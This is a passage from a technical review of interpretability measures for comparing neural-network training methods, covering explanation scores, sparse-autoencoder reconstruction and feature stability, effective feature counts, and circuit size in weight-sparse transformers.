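A training method can get a higher explanation score by producing more single-word features. Suppose that such features score 0.95 on average and more abstract ones score 0.75. If 90% of method A's units are single-word features, its average is 0.93. If half of method B's are, its average is 0.85. Method A's units are easier to name, but they don't show how the network uses context, and a network with random weights might score just as high.

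The neurons of the sparse language model trained on children's stories scored 0.866, against 0.605 for a dense model. This shows that the sparse model's neurons are easier to describe, but a measure such as token entropy is needed to tell whether sparse training separated abstract concepts or produced more detectors for particular words.

Explanation scores can still detect some failures. The noise control scored near chance, and when Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on only a million tokens, the scores fell sharply in deeper layers. So a very low average is a good reason to look for a problem. But the scores did not detect the poor reconstruction of very small SAEs with only four active entries. These SAEs reconstructed Pythia-1B's activations much less well than the standard ones, yet had similar explanation scores.

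A low score also doesn't prove that a unit is hard to understand. Paulo and colleagues found an SAE entry that makes a model produce words connected with reputation. Its detection score was only 0.6, apparently because no simple property of the input predicts when it fires. The explainer may also miss a pattern that people would see. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) avoids this problem by leaving out the description. People looked for the one passage in a group that did not activate the unit. They were right 65% of the time on average across 56 units, and 78% of the time when the activating passages came from the top of the unit's activation range. Units that fire on a single word should still be among the easiest in this test.

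### Baselines for an explanation score

A copy of the network with random weights shows how high a score the text and architecture produce without learning. Each training method needs its own copy, because the resulting models may differ in architecture or the size of their weights. If model A scores 0.93 and its random copy 0.92, while model B scores 0.85 and its copy 0.70, training has raised A's score by 0.01 and B's by 0.15. Heap and colleagues also re-randomised trained models while keeping the scale of their weights. On several measures, these copies behaved more like the trained models than the step-0 copies did, so they are the stricter baseline.

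Subtracting the random copy's baseline score can still miss what a network learned. Training could replace single-word features with abstract ones that are equally easy to describe, which would leave the average score unchanged even though the network had learned a great deal. The random copy is most useful for keeping researchers from crediting training with a score the network would have had without it.

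*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) compared two methods of translating a model's weight matrices into words and scored how similar in meaning the resulting words were. The newer method, the tuned lens, produced higher scores, even for randomly generated matrices. Without those matrices as a baseline, the comparison would have greatly exaggerated the improvement.

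A second kind of baseline randomises the SAE instead of the network. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on the language model Gemma-2-2B while keeping some of their parts at or near random values. One version fixed the directions used to rebuild the activations. Another fixed the weights that determine which inputs activate each entry, and trained only the activation thresholds and the directions. A third trained the directions but kept them close to their random starting points. These SAEs scored 0.87 on automated interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. These scores come from single runs, so the exact gap is uncertain, but it is small enough that a high score is poor evidence that an SAE has found the network's own features.

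Tests of a unit's effects may work better. Paulo and colleagues strengthened a unit while the model was writing and measured how much the resulting text helped a scorer predict the unit's description. Trained SAEs scored clearly higher than SAEs with random weights, especially when they strengthened the units more.

Scorers may also be able to tell which test passages activate a feature without using its explanation. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined fuzzing results for 500 features of GPT-2 on Neuronpedia, a public site for SAE features. Non-activating passages had 3.6 marked tokens on average, and activating ones had 1.9. A rule that was given the number of marked tokens in the non-activating passages, and classified passages by counting, was right 96.9% of the time, averaged over the two kinds of passage. Language models given the explanations were right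 83.8% of the time. Even a rule that inferred the number of marked tokens from the unlabelled passages was right 90.5% of the time.

The language models may not have been counting marks, however, since the accuracy of Llama 3.1 70B barely changed when Chen equalised the marks. Heap and colleagues used the same model, and their noise control adds confidence because a scorer that exploited such clues should have scored above chance there too. Gemini 2.0 Flash may be more susceptible to a different clue, whether the middle token is marked. It accepted activating passages 24 percentage points less often when that token was unmarked, although those passages may have been harder. Chen recommends reporting the best score that a rule can reach without reading the description, and checking that the scorer does worse with descriptions of other units.

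### What separates 835 vision models

For image networks, Zimmermann and colleagues avoid descriptions altogether. Their machine interpretability score comes from the forced choice in which the DreamSim embedding model replaces people. The probability of a right answer is

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(d₁ − d₂) / α))

where d₁ is the correct query image's average similarity to the strongly activating references minus that to the weakly activating ones, and d₂ is the same difference for the other image. (The printed formula multiplies by α instead, but with their value of 0.16 no score could then exceed about 0.65, and they report scores up to 0.99.) They chose α using 5% of the units that people had judged, and it is the only number they fitted.

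Suppose a unit responds to stripes, and the query images are a tiger and a snowfield. The tiger's average similarity is 0.45 to the strongly activating images and 0.25 to the weakly activating ones, so d₁ is 0.20. For the snowfield, the similarities are 0.25 and 0.40, so d₂ is −0.15. The difference between d₁ and d₂ is 0.35, which gives a probability of about 0.90.

The score's correlation of 0.98 with human results is weaker evidence that it can rank models than it appears. The correlation covers 14 experimental conditions, because people had judged two of the nine models in several settings. Human accuracy ranged from roughly 60% to 90% across these conditions, whereas most of the models scored close to 80% on the standard task, so much of the correlation may come from differences in difficulty between settings. Two older image similarity measures also reached 0.98 and 0.99 across conditions,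 but only 0.50 and 0.70 across individual units, compared with 0.80 for DreamSim. The agreement on individual units is better evidence that the method works.

Scoring every unit of a model takes an average of less than an hour on one graphics processor. The average scores of the 835 models differed mainly because of their least clear units, while the clearest units were about equally clear in all of them. In the models with the widest spread, the scores formed two groups, one just above chance. So a training method could raise a model's average by removing its most confusing units without making the others clearer. Reporting the distribution of scores would reveal this.

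Architecture also affects a model's average score. Linear and convolutional layers generally scored higher than normalisation layers, so two models' averages can differ because they contain different mixtures of layers. Among linear and convolutional layers, those that were wide relative to the rest of their network scored higher. Superposition would predict this, but width may also correlate with depth or other properties.

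The score may favour simple features, as explanation scores do. One sign is that a ResNet-50's score rose early in training, mainly in its later layers, and then fell. Zimmermann and colleagues suspect that the network first learns detectors for colours and simple shapes and later replaces them with more complex ones. The units whose scores dropped most were consistent with this. Zimmermann and colleagues also suggest training networks to maximise the score, but warn that this could produce networks that score well and remain hard to interpret. If one of the training methods being compared directly optimises the score, the comparison needs a different measure.

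### Whether a repeated test gives the same score

Explanation scores can change when researchers repeat the procedure on the same feature. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) varied one part of the procedure at a time for SAEs trained on two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. They measured reliability as the share of the variation in scores that comes from stable differences between features. For example, if the variance between features is 0.01 and the variance between repeated scores for the same feature is 0.03, reliability is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.03), or 0.25. In the table, the first number is for Pythia and the second is for Apertus.

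| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample of activating passages | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 |
| Collection of texts | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 |
| Explainer | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 |
| Wording of the description | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 |

The team treats values below 0.5 as poor. By that standard, every test was unreliable when the passages changed, and fuzzing was unreliable throughout, even when only the wording of the description changed. This is a concern because fuzzing scores matched human judgments best in Paulo and colleagues' study. Both findings can be true because a test can match human judgments on one set of passages and give different results on another. Reliability is also low when all features score about the same, even if each feature's score hardly changes.

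Averages vary less than these figures for individual features. Pythia's average detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four text collections. Its average simulation score, however, ranged from 0.567 to 0.705, and variation that large could easily hide a difference between two training methods or create a false one. Using the same texts for both models removes the most obvious risk. But when van der Ben and colleagues held the procedure fixed and compared three SAE designs, the differences were mostly small and did not consistently favour one design across the tests.

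A comparison of training methods can also require an interpretation to score well on repeated tests before counting a unit as interpretable. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) applies this rule to single weights in sparse and dense transformers. A weight counts only if its interpretation averages at least 0.75 over ten held-out sets of text and scores outside the range expected for uninterpretable weights. In the sparse models, about a quarter of the weights with a large effect on prediction error passed. The dense models had few such weights, and their interpretations held up less well on new text.

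## Measuring with sparse autoencoders: reconstruction error and feature counts

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) supply the units for many explanation scores, and they also provide measures that need no evaluator. If an SAE can accurately rebuild a layer's activations from a few directions at a time, the layer may have a simpler structure than one with a higher reconstruction error. Researchers can also count the directions that the SAE uses. These measures are also easy to compute, so they are attractive for comparing training methods, but they depend on many things other than the network.

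### The autoencoder and its training loss

Let x be the list of a layer's activations for one input. The simplest kind of SAE turns x into a code z, with one number for each entry in its dictionary, and then turns the code back into an approximation x̂ of the activations:

z = ReLU(Ex + b)

x̂ = Dz

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so most of the code can be zero. Each column of the matrix D is a direction, and x̂ is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by its entry's value. Training adjusts E, b and D to minimise the average of

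loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |zᵢ|

over many inputs. The squared distance between x and x̂ is the reconstruction error. The sum is a penalty on activity, which pushes most entries to zero, and λ sets its strength.

In the toy layer, the columns of D would be the dog direction, (1, 0), and the French direction, (0.6, 0.8). If the rows of E are (1, −0.75) and (0, 1.25) and b is zero, a French text about a dog, with activations (1.6, 0.8), gets the code (1, 1) and the reconstruction is exact. The −0.75 in the row for dogs removes the interference from the French direction.

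The penalty makes the values in the code slightly too small. If the right value for an entry is 1 and no other entry is active, the loss is lowest at 1 − λ/2, or 0.95 when λ is 0.1. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) avoided this with TopK autoencoders, which keep the k largest values in the code, set the rest to zero and minimise only the squared error. Two common later types are BatchTopK, which applies the limit to a whole batch of inputs, so that k is only an average, and JumpReLU, which learns a separate threshold for each entry.

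### Error, explained variance and loss recovered

Raw squared error depends on how large the activations are. Researchers therefore usually report explained variance:

explained variance = 1 − (mean of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (mean of ‖x − x̄‖²)

where x̄ is the average of the layer's activations over all inputs. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always predicting the average scores 0.

Suppose a layer's activations have a variance of 10 and the SAE leaves a squared error of 2, so the explained variance is 0.8. If we double every activation and halve the weights that read them, the network's outputs stay the same. If the SAE's code doubles too, its error rises to 8 and the variance to 40. The raw error has quadrupled only because the units changed, while the explained variance is still 0.8.

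Scale still affects explained variance, because it affects how the SAE trains. When the activations and the code double, the squared error grows fourfold but the penalty only twofold, so the same λ penalizes the code half as strongly relative to the error. An SAE retrained on the doubled activations would use more entries of the code and reconstruct more of the variance. Many researchers therefore rescale each list of activations to length 1 before training the SAE.

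Explained variance is hard to interpret without the average number of active (nonzero) entries in the code, because using more entries makes reconstruction easier. Dictionary size matters for the same reason. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely large dictionary could reconstruct everything perfectly with one active entry, by having a direction for every possible activation. Such an SAE would reveal nothing about the network's structure.

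Low error also doesn't guarantee that the SAE keeps what the network uses, so researchers replace the activations with their reconstruction and check how well the network still predicts. If the network's normal loss is L, its loss with the reconstruction is Lᵣ, and its loss with all of the layer's activations set to zero is L₀, then

loss recovered = (L₀ − Lᵣ) / (L₀ − L)

Setting a whole layer to zero usually does enormous damage, so even a poor reconstruction scores well. When Gao and colleagues put their largest SAE into GPT-4, it recovered 98.2% of the loss, yet GPT-4 then predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of its compute. The measure can also rank models misleadingly. If reconstruction raises the loss from 3.0 to 3.2 in two models, but zeroing the layer raises it to 13 in one and 7 in the other, the first scores 98% and the second 95%, even though the SAEs did equal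 damage. Heap and colleagues note that the measure makes no sense for networks with random weights, because their loss is very poor with or without the reconstruction.

Papers also report dead entries, which have stopped activating. Gao and colleagues call an entry dead after 10 million tokens without activity. Up to 90% of entries died without countermeasures, but only 7% died in their largest SAE, which had 16 million entries and used all of their countermeasures. Two SAEs with the same total number of entries can therefore have very different numbers of working ones.

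### Different scores for the same network

Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, trained many SAEs on the language model Llama 3.1 8B to measure how much data SAEs need. The results also show how much explained variance can change when the model stays the same. Unless otherwise noted in the table, the SAEs had about 32,000 entries, kept 32 active, and were trained on layer 15 activations from web text.

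| What varied | Settings | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|
| Layer | 5, 15, 25 | 0.713, 0.681, 0.697 |
| Dictionary size | 16,000, 32,000, 64,000, 128,000 | 0.653, 0.681, 0.703, 0.720 |
| Text | web pages, mathematics, Python code | 0.680, 0.667, 0.716 |
| Active entries (and SAE type) | 32, about 100 | 0.681, 0.763 |

Each number comes from a single training run, so the smallest differences may be due to chance. A gap of three or four points between two training methods would be no larger than the gap between web text and Python code in the same layer of the same model.

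Sparse autoencoders generally reconstruct the activations of larger models less accurately. With dictionaries of about 32,000 entries and 32 active at a time, Koriagin and colleagues found an explained variance of 0.796 for Qwen3-1.7B and 0.743 for Qwen3-8B. Gao and colleagues had found that larger models in the GPT-4 family needed larger dictionaries to reach the same error, and that the error fell more slowly for larger models as the dictionaries grew. Larger models may represent more features, but their layers are also wider, which would lower the explained variance even if the activations had no structure. If activations were pure noise spread evenly in all directions, any 32 perpendicular directions would capture 6% of the variance in a layer of 512 neurons and less than 1% in a layer of 4,096.

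No dictionary size is neutral when comparing models of different widths. Using the same size for both puts the wider model at a disadvantage, while making size proportional to width gives it more entries to choose from. Reusing an SAE learning rate and penalty tuned on method A's model can also bias the comparison, because method B's SAE may have more dead entries and a larger error for that reason alone. It is fairer to tune separately for each model, train SAEs of several sizes and sparsity levels on each, and compare the resulting curves on the same text.

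If method A's curve is higher throughout, its activations fit a sparse code better, but they may not be easier to understand. In *The Geometric Wall*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) studied 844 public SAEs covering every layer of two Gemma 2 models. They treated each layer's activations as points on a surface and estimated how curved it was. In layers with more curvature, the error fell more slowly as dictionaries grew. Curvature predicted this rate better than depth did, even for blocks of neighbouring layers left out of the fit. To separate curvature from other properties, the team also trained SAEs on 150 artificial surfaces. There, the number of dimensions mainly determined how fast the error fell, and curvature best predicted how much error remained with the largest dictionary, with almost none remaining on flat surfaces.

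People can understand some curved structures. Earlier studies that Zaher and colleagues cite found that language models arrange cyclic concepts in circles. If a training method produced more of these circles, its model would be harder for an SAE to reconstruct but not necessarily harder for a person to understand. Conversely, SigLIP had the best reconstruction of Colin and colleagues' six vision models, but its features were among those that people found hardest to understand.

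Zaher and colleagues also found that a few unusually large activations in each layer could dominate the average error, so they left out the extremes. Otherwise, a training method that produces more of these outliers would seem to change the whole layer.

### Different features from different seeds

Two SAEs can reconstruct the same activations equally well using different directions. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reported that SAE training was robust across two random seeds, which determine the starting weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found much less agreement between individual features. They paired the features of one SAE with those of another to make the pairs as similar as possible overall, once using the weights that detect each feature and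 once using the direction it writes. A feature counted as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

By this standard, two SAEs with about 32,000 entries, trained on the same layer of Pythia-160M, shared 42% of their features. For Llama 3 8B, SAEs with 131,000 entries shared 30%. Even among nine SAEs trained with different seeds, about 35% of an SAE's features had no counterpart in any of the other eight. The overlap was smaller for larger dictionaries and for more active entries, and it grew with longer training. Paulo and Belrose note that earlier studies with more than 90% overlap used smaller dictionaries and ReLU SAEs, which were also more stable in their own tests.

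Many of the unshared features were easy to describe. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description had a detection score of 0.865. If only one of two models' SAEs contains such a feature, the seed may be the reason, rather than the training method.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and measured how often each feature reappeared. They called a feature stable if at least 95% of the other SAEs had a similar direction, and unstable if at most 5% did. They also tried other types of SAE on the same layer, all with 16,384 entries.

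| SAE type | Active entries | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with penalty | 91 | 0.856 | 76% | 0.6% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 62% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 50% | 11.8% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 60% | 3.8% |

JumpReLU and the denser TopK reconstruct equally well, but TopK has three times as many unstable features. More training reduced TopK's share of unstable features, but that share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

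The unstable features are numerous, but removing them barely affected reconstruction or GPT-2's predictions, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones to allow for the unstable features' lower activity. Individual unstable directions differed between seeds, but together they occupied much the same part of the activation space. The team compares this to choosing axes for a plane, where many pairs of directions describe the same points. When they created artificial data with 20 of 100 true features in a shared plane, those 20 reappeared in only about a quarter of runs, while the other 80 nearly always did. This shows that sharing a plane can make features unstable, but not that it accounts for every unstable feature in GPT-2.

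Stability also helps distinguish trained models from random ones, which explanation scores often fail to do. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features fell sharply, although some features still had high detection scores. In a comparison of training methods, fitting SAEs with several seeds on each model would therefore show both how much the scores vary by chance and how many features recur.

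An SAE can reconstruct activations well before its features are stable. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on different amounts of data with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. For Gemma-2-2B, reconstruction was close to the reference after only 5 million tokens, and closer still after 25 million. But strict matches with the reference's features rose from 2% at 5 million tokens to 29% at 50 million. Selecting activations for diversity instead of at random made reconstruction worse but raised automated explanation scores in 79% of the matched comparisons, so the two measures can rank settings in opposite orders.

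Korznikov and colleagues tested whether the features an SAE learns are the right ones, using artificial data with 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions. Some features were common and others very rare, with about 20 active at a time, and the SAEs had the right number of entries. All four types of SAE reached an explained variance of about 0.71. TopK recovered 43% of the true features, but the other three recovered only 7% to 9%, almost all of them common ones. An SAE can therefore explain most of the variance and miss nearly all of the features, at least when the rare features contribute little to the variance.

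### From counting entries to an effective feature count

Counting the active entries in an SAE's dictionary is an unreliable way to compare superposition (having more features than neurons) across models, because the count depends partly on the dictionary size the researcher chooses. A larger dictionary usually has more active entries, and some of these come from feature splitting, in which several specific entries replace a general one. For example, a small SAE might have one entry for dogs, while a larger SAE trained on the same network might have one for each common breed.

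Rare entries are another problem. An entry that fires once in a million tokens counts as much as one that fires in every sentence, and a longer sample of text will reveal more of these rare entries. A threshold for how often an entry must fire would help, but the count would then depend on the threshold.

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, give each entry a weight that depends on its share of the activity. If pᵢ is the total activation of entry i over a sample of inputs, divided by the total for all entries, the effective number of features is

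F = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ)

with natural logarithms. The sum, with its minus sign, is the entropy of the shares, the same quantity that Heap and colleagues calculated over tokens. Dividing F by the number of neurons N gives the effective features per neuron, ψ = F/N.

Suppose an SAE on a two-neuron layer has four active entries with shares of 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125. The entropy is 1.213, so F is about 3.36 and ψ is 1.68. If the shares were equal, F would be 4 and ψ would be 2. Adding a fifth entry with 1% of the activity raises the plain count from 4 to 5 but F only from 3.36 to 3.51. In one layer of Pythia-70M, about 21,000 SAE entries were active, and Bereska and colleagues calculated 5,600 effective features. (Elsewhere they put the peak for the same layer at about 10,000, so the exact figure is unclear.)

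Bereska and colleagues interpret F as the smallest number of neurons that could carry these features without interference, and a ψ above 1 as superposition. But when activity is very uneven, F can be lower than the number of neurons needed. For example, three features with shares of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 give an F of 1.48 and, in a two-neuron layer, a ψ of 0.74. Three features cannot fit into two dimensions without overlap, so there can be superposition even when ψ is below 1. If ψ is above 1, more entries are active than there are neurons, but this is evidence of superposition only if the entries correspond to features of the network.

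The weighting also does not correct for feature splitting. If the entry with half of the activity splits into two equal ones, F rises from 3.36 to 4.76, and if every entry splits evenly in two, F doubles. The measure is useful only if splitting stops as the dictionary grows.

### How well the count holds up

Bereska and colleagues first tested the measure on 100 toy networks that compressed 20 features into five neurons, where they could calculate superposition directly from the weights. They then trained an SAE with 40 entries on each network's activations and calculated F from the SAE alone. The two sets of values correlated at 0.94. This shows that F rises and falls with superposition in these networks, so it can be used to compare them, but it doesn't show that F's absolute values are correct.

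To test for splitting, they trained networks with 64 hidden neurons to decide whether the number of ones among four chosen bits was odd or even, and varied the SAE's dictionary from half to 16 times the number of neurons. With λ at 0.1 or 1, F levelled off as the dictionary grew. At 0.01 it kept growing, which the team attributes to splitting, and at 10 the penalty suppressed the features. A plateau is good evidence that the count reflects something in the network, but in a language model with many rare features, it may appear only with a dictionary too large to train in practice.

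Because these settings change the count, Bereska and colleagues recommend comparing networks only under identical settings. This may not be enough, because the same λ is a weaker penalty for a network with larger activations. If method A's network has larger activations than method B's, its SAE may split more features, which would raise its F. Rescaling the activations first, or checking that both networks are on their plateaus, would reduce this risk.

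Stopping the network's own training too early can also distort such measurements. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes a toy network with 20 features and 20 neurons, so it had no need for superposition. When each feature was absent 99% of the time, about 82% of the features appeared to be in superposition after 1,500 training steps. After 8,000 steps, none did. Rare features appear in few training batches, and the network had not finished learning them at 1,500 steps. A slower training method can therefore look as if it produces more superposition. The experiment classified features one by one instead of calculating F, but calculating F carries a similar risk.

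### Fewer effective features under dropout

A network trained with dropout has to spread each feature over several neurons to avoid losing it when one is switched off. According to an earlier study that Bereska and colleagues cite, this makes neurons more polysemantic. They considered that it might also increase the measured superposition, but they found the opposite when they trained small networks on the parity task with dropout rates from 0 to 90%. The number of effective features fell steadily as dropout increased, by up to half. The drop was sharp in narrow networks and smaller in wide ones.

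Their explanation is that redundant copies of a feature use up room. In a layer of four neurons, four features could each have their own neuron. If the network spreads each feature over all four neurons, it might keep only two features, with the directions (1, 1, 1, 1) and (1, 1, −1, −1). Every neuron then responds to both features, so all four neurons are polysemantic. But the directions are perpendicular, and if both features are equally active, F falls from 4 to 2 and ψ from 1 to 0.5. The effect is weaker in wide networks, which have spare room. This fits the explanation, but the team did not directly check how the features were spread.

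Accuracy also fell, so the networks may have had fewer features partly because they had learned less. Comparing networks with and without dropout at equal accuracy would help separate this from dropout's own effect on the number of features. The result also seems at odds with the clearer neurons that Dreyer and colleagues found in VGG networks with dropout. But those networks were much larger and did a different task, and dropout may produce duplicate neurons in one setting and features spread over many neurons in another.

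Whether a lower count makes a network easier to understand depends on how someone studies it. A person who reads individual neurons would find the four-neuron layer harder after dropout, because each neuron now responds to two things. A person who reads SAE entries would have less work, with only two to describe. But F doesn't measure how hard each entry is to describe, and ten features that no one can name are harder to understand than a hundred that each detect a familiar word.

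The best case for preferring a low count comes from a network that Bereska and colleagues trained to add numbers modulo 53. The network first memorised its training examples, and its count of effective features dropped sharply when it began to solve new problems. They interpret this as a switch from storing answers to using a general rule, which should be easier to follow than a long list of answers. However, this was a single training run, and they did not test whether people found the later network easier to understand. The count also fell under dropout, but there performance got worse, so a low count is difficult to interpret without the accuracy beside it. Even with the accuracy, a separate test is needed to show whether people can understand the features. Bereska and colleagues make a similar point about adversarial training, which has a reputation for producing clearer features but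 sometimes raised the count.

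## Comparing the size of the circuit that performs a task

Circuit size reflects how a network combines features to produce an answer, which a count of a layer's features doesn't show. To measure it, a researcher chooses a task, removes as much of the model as possible while keeping its loss on the task at a set target, and counts the parts that remain. If method A's models need fewer parts than method B's for the same tasks, a person has less to trace in method A's models.

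In November 2025, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI used this measure to compare ordinary transformers with weight-sparse ones, in which training forces most weights to zero.

### Pruning a model down to a circuit

A node in their circuits is a single neuron, a channel inside an attention head, or a residual-stream channel that a layer reads from or writes to. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. Their main measure of circuit size is the number of edges, which they average across tasks with a geometric mean so that one huge circuit does not dominate.

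There are far too many subsets of nodes to try them all, so the team trained an on/off switch for each node. Each switch has a number between −1 and 1, and the node stays if the number is positive. The model's weights don't change. Only the switches do, to minimise

task loss + c × (number of nodes kept)

where c sets the price of a node. Since a small change in a switch's number usually has no effect, there is no gradient to follow, and the team used the gradient of a smooth curve instead. They then searched for the number of nodes that exactly reaches the target loss, normally 0.15. At that loss, the model typically gives the right answer a probability of about 86%.

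The result is the smallest circuit that the search found, and a smaller one may exist. When the team instead picked nodes by a gradient-based estimate of their importance, the circuits were much larger. A comparison is therefore fair only if the search works equally well on both models. To make comparisons fairer, the team retuned the search settings for every combination of model and task, using 256 pruning runs each time.

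A removed node still needs a value, because later layers use it as input. Zero ablation sets it to 0, and mean ablation sets it to its average over the training text. Suppose a neuron is always close to 3 and later layers depend on that value. Mean ablation keeps the value near 3 without including the neuron in the circuit, but under zero ablation the circuit may have to include the neuron just to provide a constant.

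A third option, activation patching, replaces the node's value with its value on a paired prompt that has a different answer. This can miss necessary parts of the circuit. In one task, for example, the model must recall whether a variable holds a set or a string. Both prompts in a pair use the same variable name, so patching leaves the name intact and the nodes that copy it seem unnecessary. Gao and colleagues got good scores more easily this way but found the circuits unsatisfying. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, had already found that measurements of how well a circuit reproduces the full model's performance are highly sensitive to such choices.

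### Training with most weights at zero

The team trained the models, which resemble GPT-2, on Python code. After every update, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually lowered the share of nonzero weights over the first half of training, to about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models. Each neuron can use only a few residual channels, which discourages the model from spreading a concept over many channels. The activation sparsity in Korznikov and colleagues' language models instead limits how many neurons fire at once. Weight sparsity directly ensures that the connections between units are sparse, as *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* explains.

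The team wrote 20 tasks, each a choice between two possible next tokens. For example, the model has to close a string with the right kind of quotation mark, or a list with the right number of brackets. Averaged over these tasks, the sparse model's circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those of a dense model with similar pretraining loss, at any given task loss. Sparse and dense models with equal pretraining loss don't seem to differ greatly in what they learned, because they mostly had high losses on the same tokens. Their losses on individual tokens correlated about as strongly as those of dense models with different random starts.

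Some of the 16-fold difference probably comes from counting edges after pruning only nodes. Suppose the circuit in each model keeps five channels that feed four neurons. In the dense model, all 20 weights between them are nonzero, so the circuit has 20 edges, even if half of them hardly matter. If each neuron in the sparse model has nonzero weights from only two of the channels, that circuit has 8 edges. Pruning edges directly, which Gao and colleagues say would be ideal, might shrink the dense circuits more than the sparse ones.

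The factor of 16 is also specific to one pair of models, and other sizes or training lengths could give a quite different figure. For a model of fixed total size, making the weights sparser gives smaller circuits but worse prediction. Making the model larger while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improves both. Training on more text lowers the pretraining loss but generally makes the circuits larger.

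The main drawback of sparse models is that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of comparable ability, partly because graphics processors are built to multiply dense blocks of numbers. Gao and colleagues have not managed to scale sparse models beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters while keeping them interpretable, and they don't expect weight-sparse training to produce frontier models. They also expect circuits for complex behaviour in more capable models to be extremely large, even under optimistic assumptions.

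### A circuit with nine edges

The circuit for closing strings is small enough to describe completely. A Python string must close with the same type of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. The model's tokenizer joins the opening mark to the bracket before it, so the string starts with one of two tokens.

In the first layer, two neurons process the opening quotation mark. One is positive for both single and double marks, so it detects that a string has opened. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. In layer 10, an attention head uses the first signal to choose which earlier token to attend to. Its query is the same at every position, so it finds the opening mark regardless of the text in between. It then copies the second signal to the end of the string, where a positive value makes the model predict a double mark and a negative value makes it predict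 a single one.

The whole circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) reports that the circuit still performs the task when the rest of the model is removed, and that the model fails at the task without the circuit.

The two neurons and the two attention channels have 41 edges to the rest of the model, of which the circuit uses 9. Gao and colleagues think a researcher might be able to find this circuit without starting from the task because it has so few connections. They are less hopeful about the bracket-counting circuit, whose six channels have 283 edges to the rest of the model. The nodes they left out of the description have another 1,217. A small circuit can therefore be hard to find, and circuit size does not measure that difficulty.

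### A replication on simple stories

Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated the experiment with two-layer models trained on short English stories. There was one dense model with 128 residual channels, and three sparse ones with 1,024 to 4,096 channels and between 1 in 64 and 1 in 500 weights nonzero. The tasks were different too:

- In the pronoun task, the model continues "when leo ran to the beach," with "he" or "she".
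- In the two-name task, it continues "when leo went to the shop, mia urged" with "him" or "her", according to the first name.
- In the question task, it ends a sentence with a question mark or a full stop.

On the first two tasks, the sparse models again had smaller circuits than the dense one at the same task loss. On the question task, only two of the three sparse models did, and by a smaller margin. Drori counted nodes instead of edges, so the advantage on the first two tasks can't come only from the way dense models accumulate edges. However, this comparison was looser than the original because the models had different numbers of nonzero weights, from 0.5 million to 1.4 million.

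Zero ablation usually gave much smaller circuits than mean ablation, so Drori used it for the rest of the project. With zero ablation, the pronoun task needed around 10 nodes, whereas mean ablation would have given circuits of about 100. For this task, changing only the ablation method therefore changes circuit size about tenfold, which is not far below the 16-fold difference between training methods.

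Someone who appears to be from Gao's team replied under the post that this surprised them, because their own experiments had generally shown the opposite. The two projects used different data, tasks and model depths, and it isn't clear which of these explains the disagreement. Until that is known, anyone reporting a circuit size should state which ablation they used, and preferably give the size under both ablations.

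### Readable circuits that the full model does not use

Drori's more serious concern is that pruning can produce a circuit that works differently from the full model. The search optimizes only for low loss and few nodes, so it can select any combination of nodes that gives the right answers.

To test this, Drori changed the pronoun task so that the right continuation was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The model has no reason to have learned this rule. Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The real task needed only a third as many nodes, so circuit size reflects something about the model. But a small circuit alone is weak evidence that the model contains the computation the circuit performs.

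Pruning can also change what individual parts do. On the real pronoun task, one attention head attends mainly to the name in the full model but equally to every token in the pruned model. The pruned circuit works only because its remaining nodes carry almost no signal except at names. In a circuit for the question task, one node detects questions only after pruning. The person who replied from Gao's side called this part of the evidence "very crisp".

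The two-name task shows that a circuit can give a clear explanation of a rule the model doesn't follow. Drori pruned on prompts where the two names had opposite genders, so a circuit could succeed by matching the first name's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second name's. On prompts where both names had the same gender, the full model was right 81% of the time, so it must have been matching the first name. Drori ran the pruning 100 times from different random starts, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits gave the right answer a probability near zero on the same-gender prompts, because they chose the opposite of the second name's gender.

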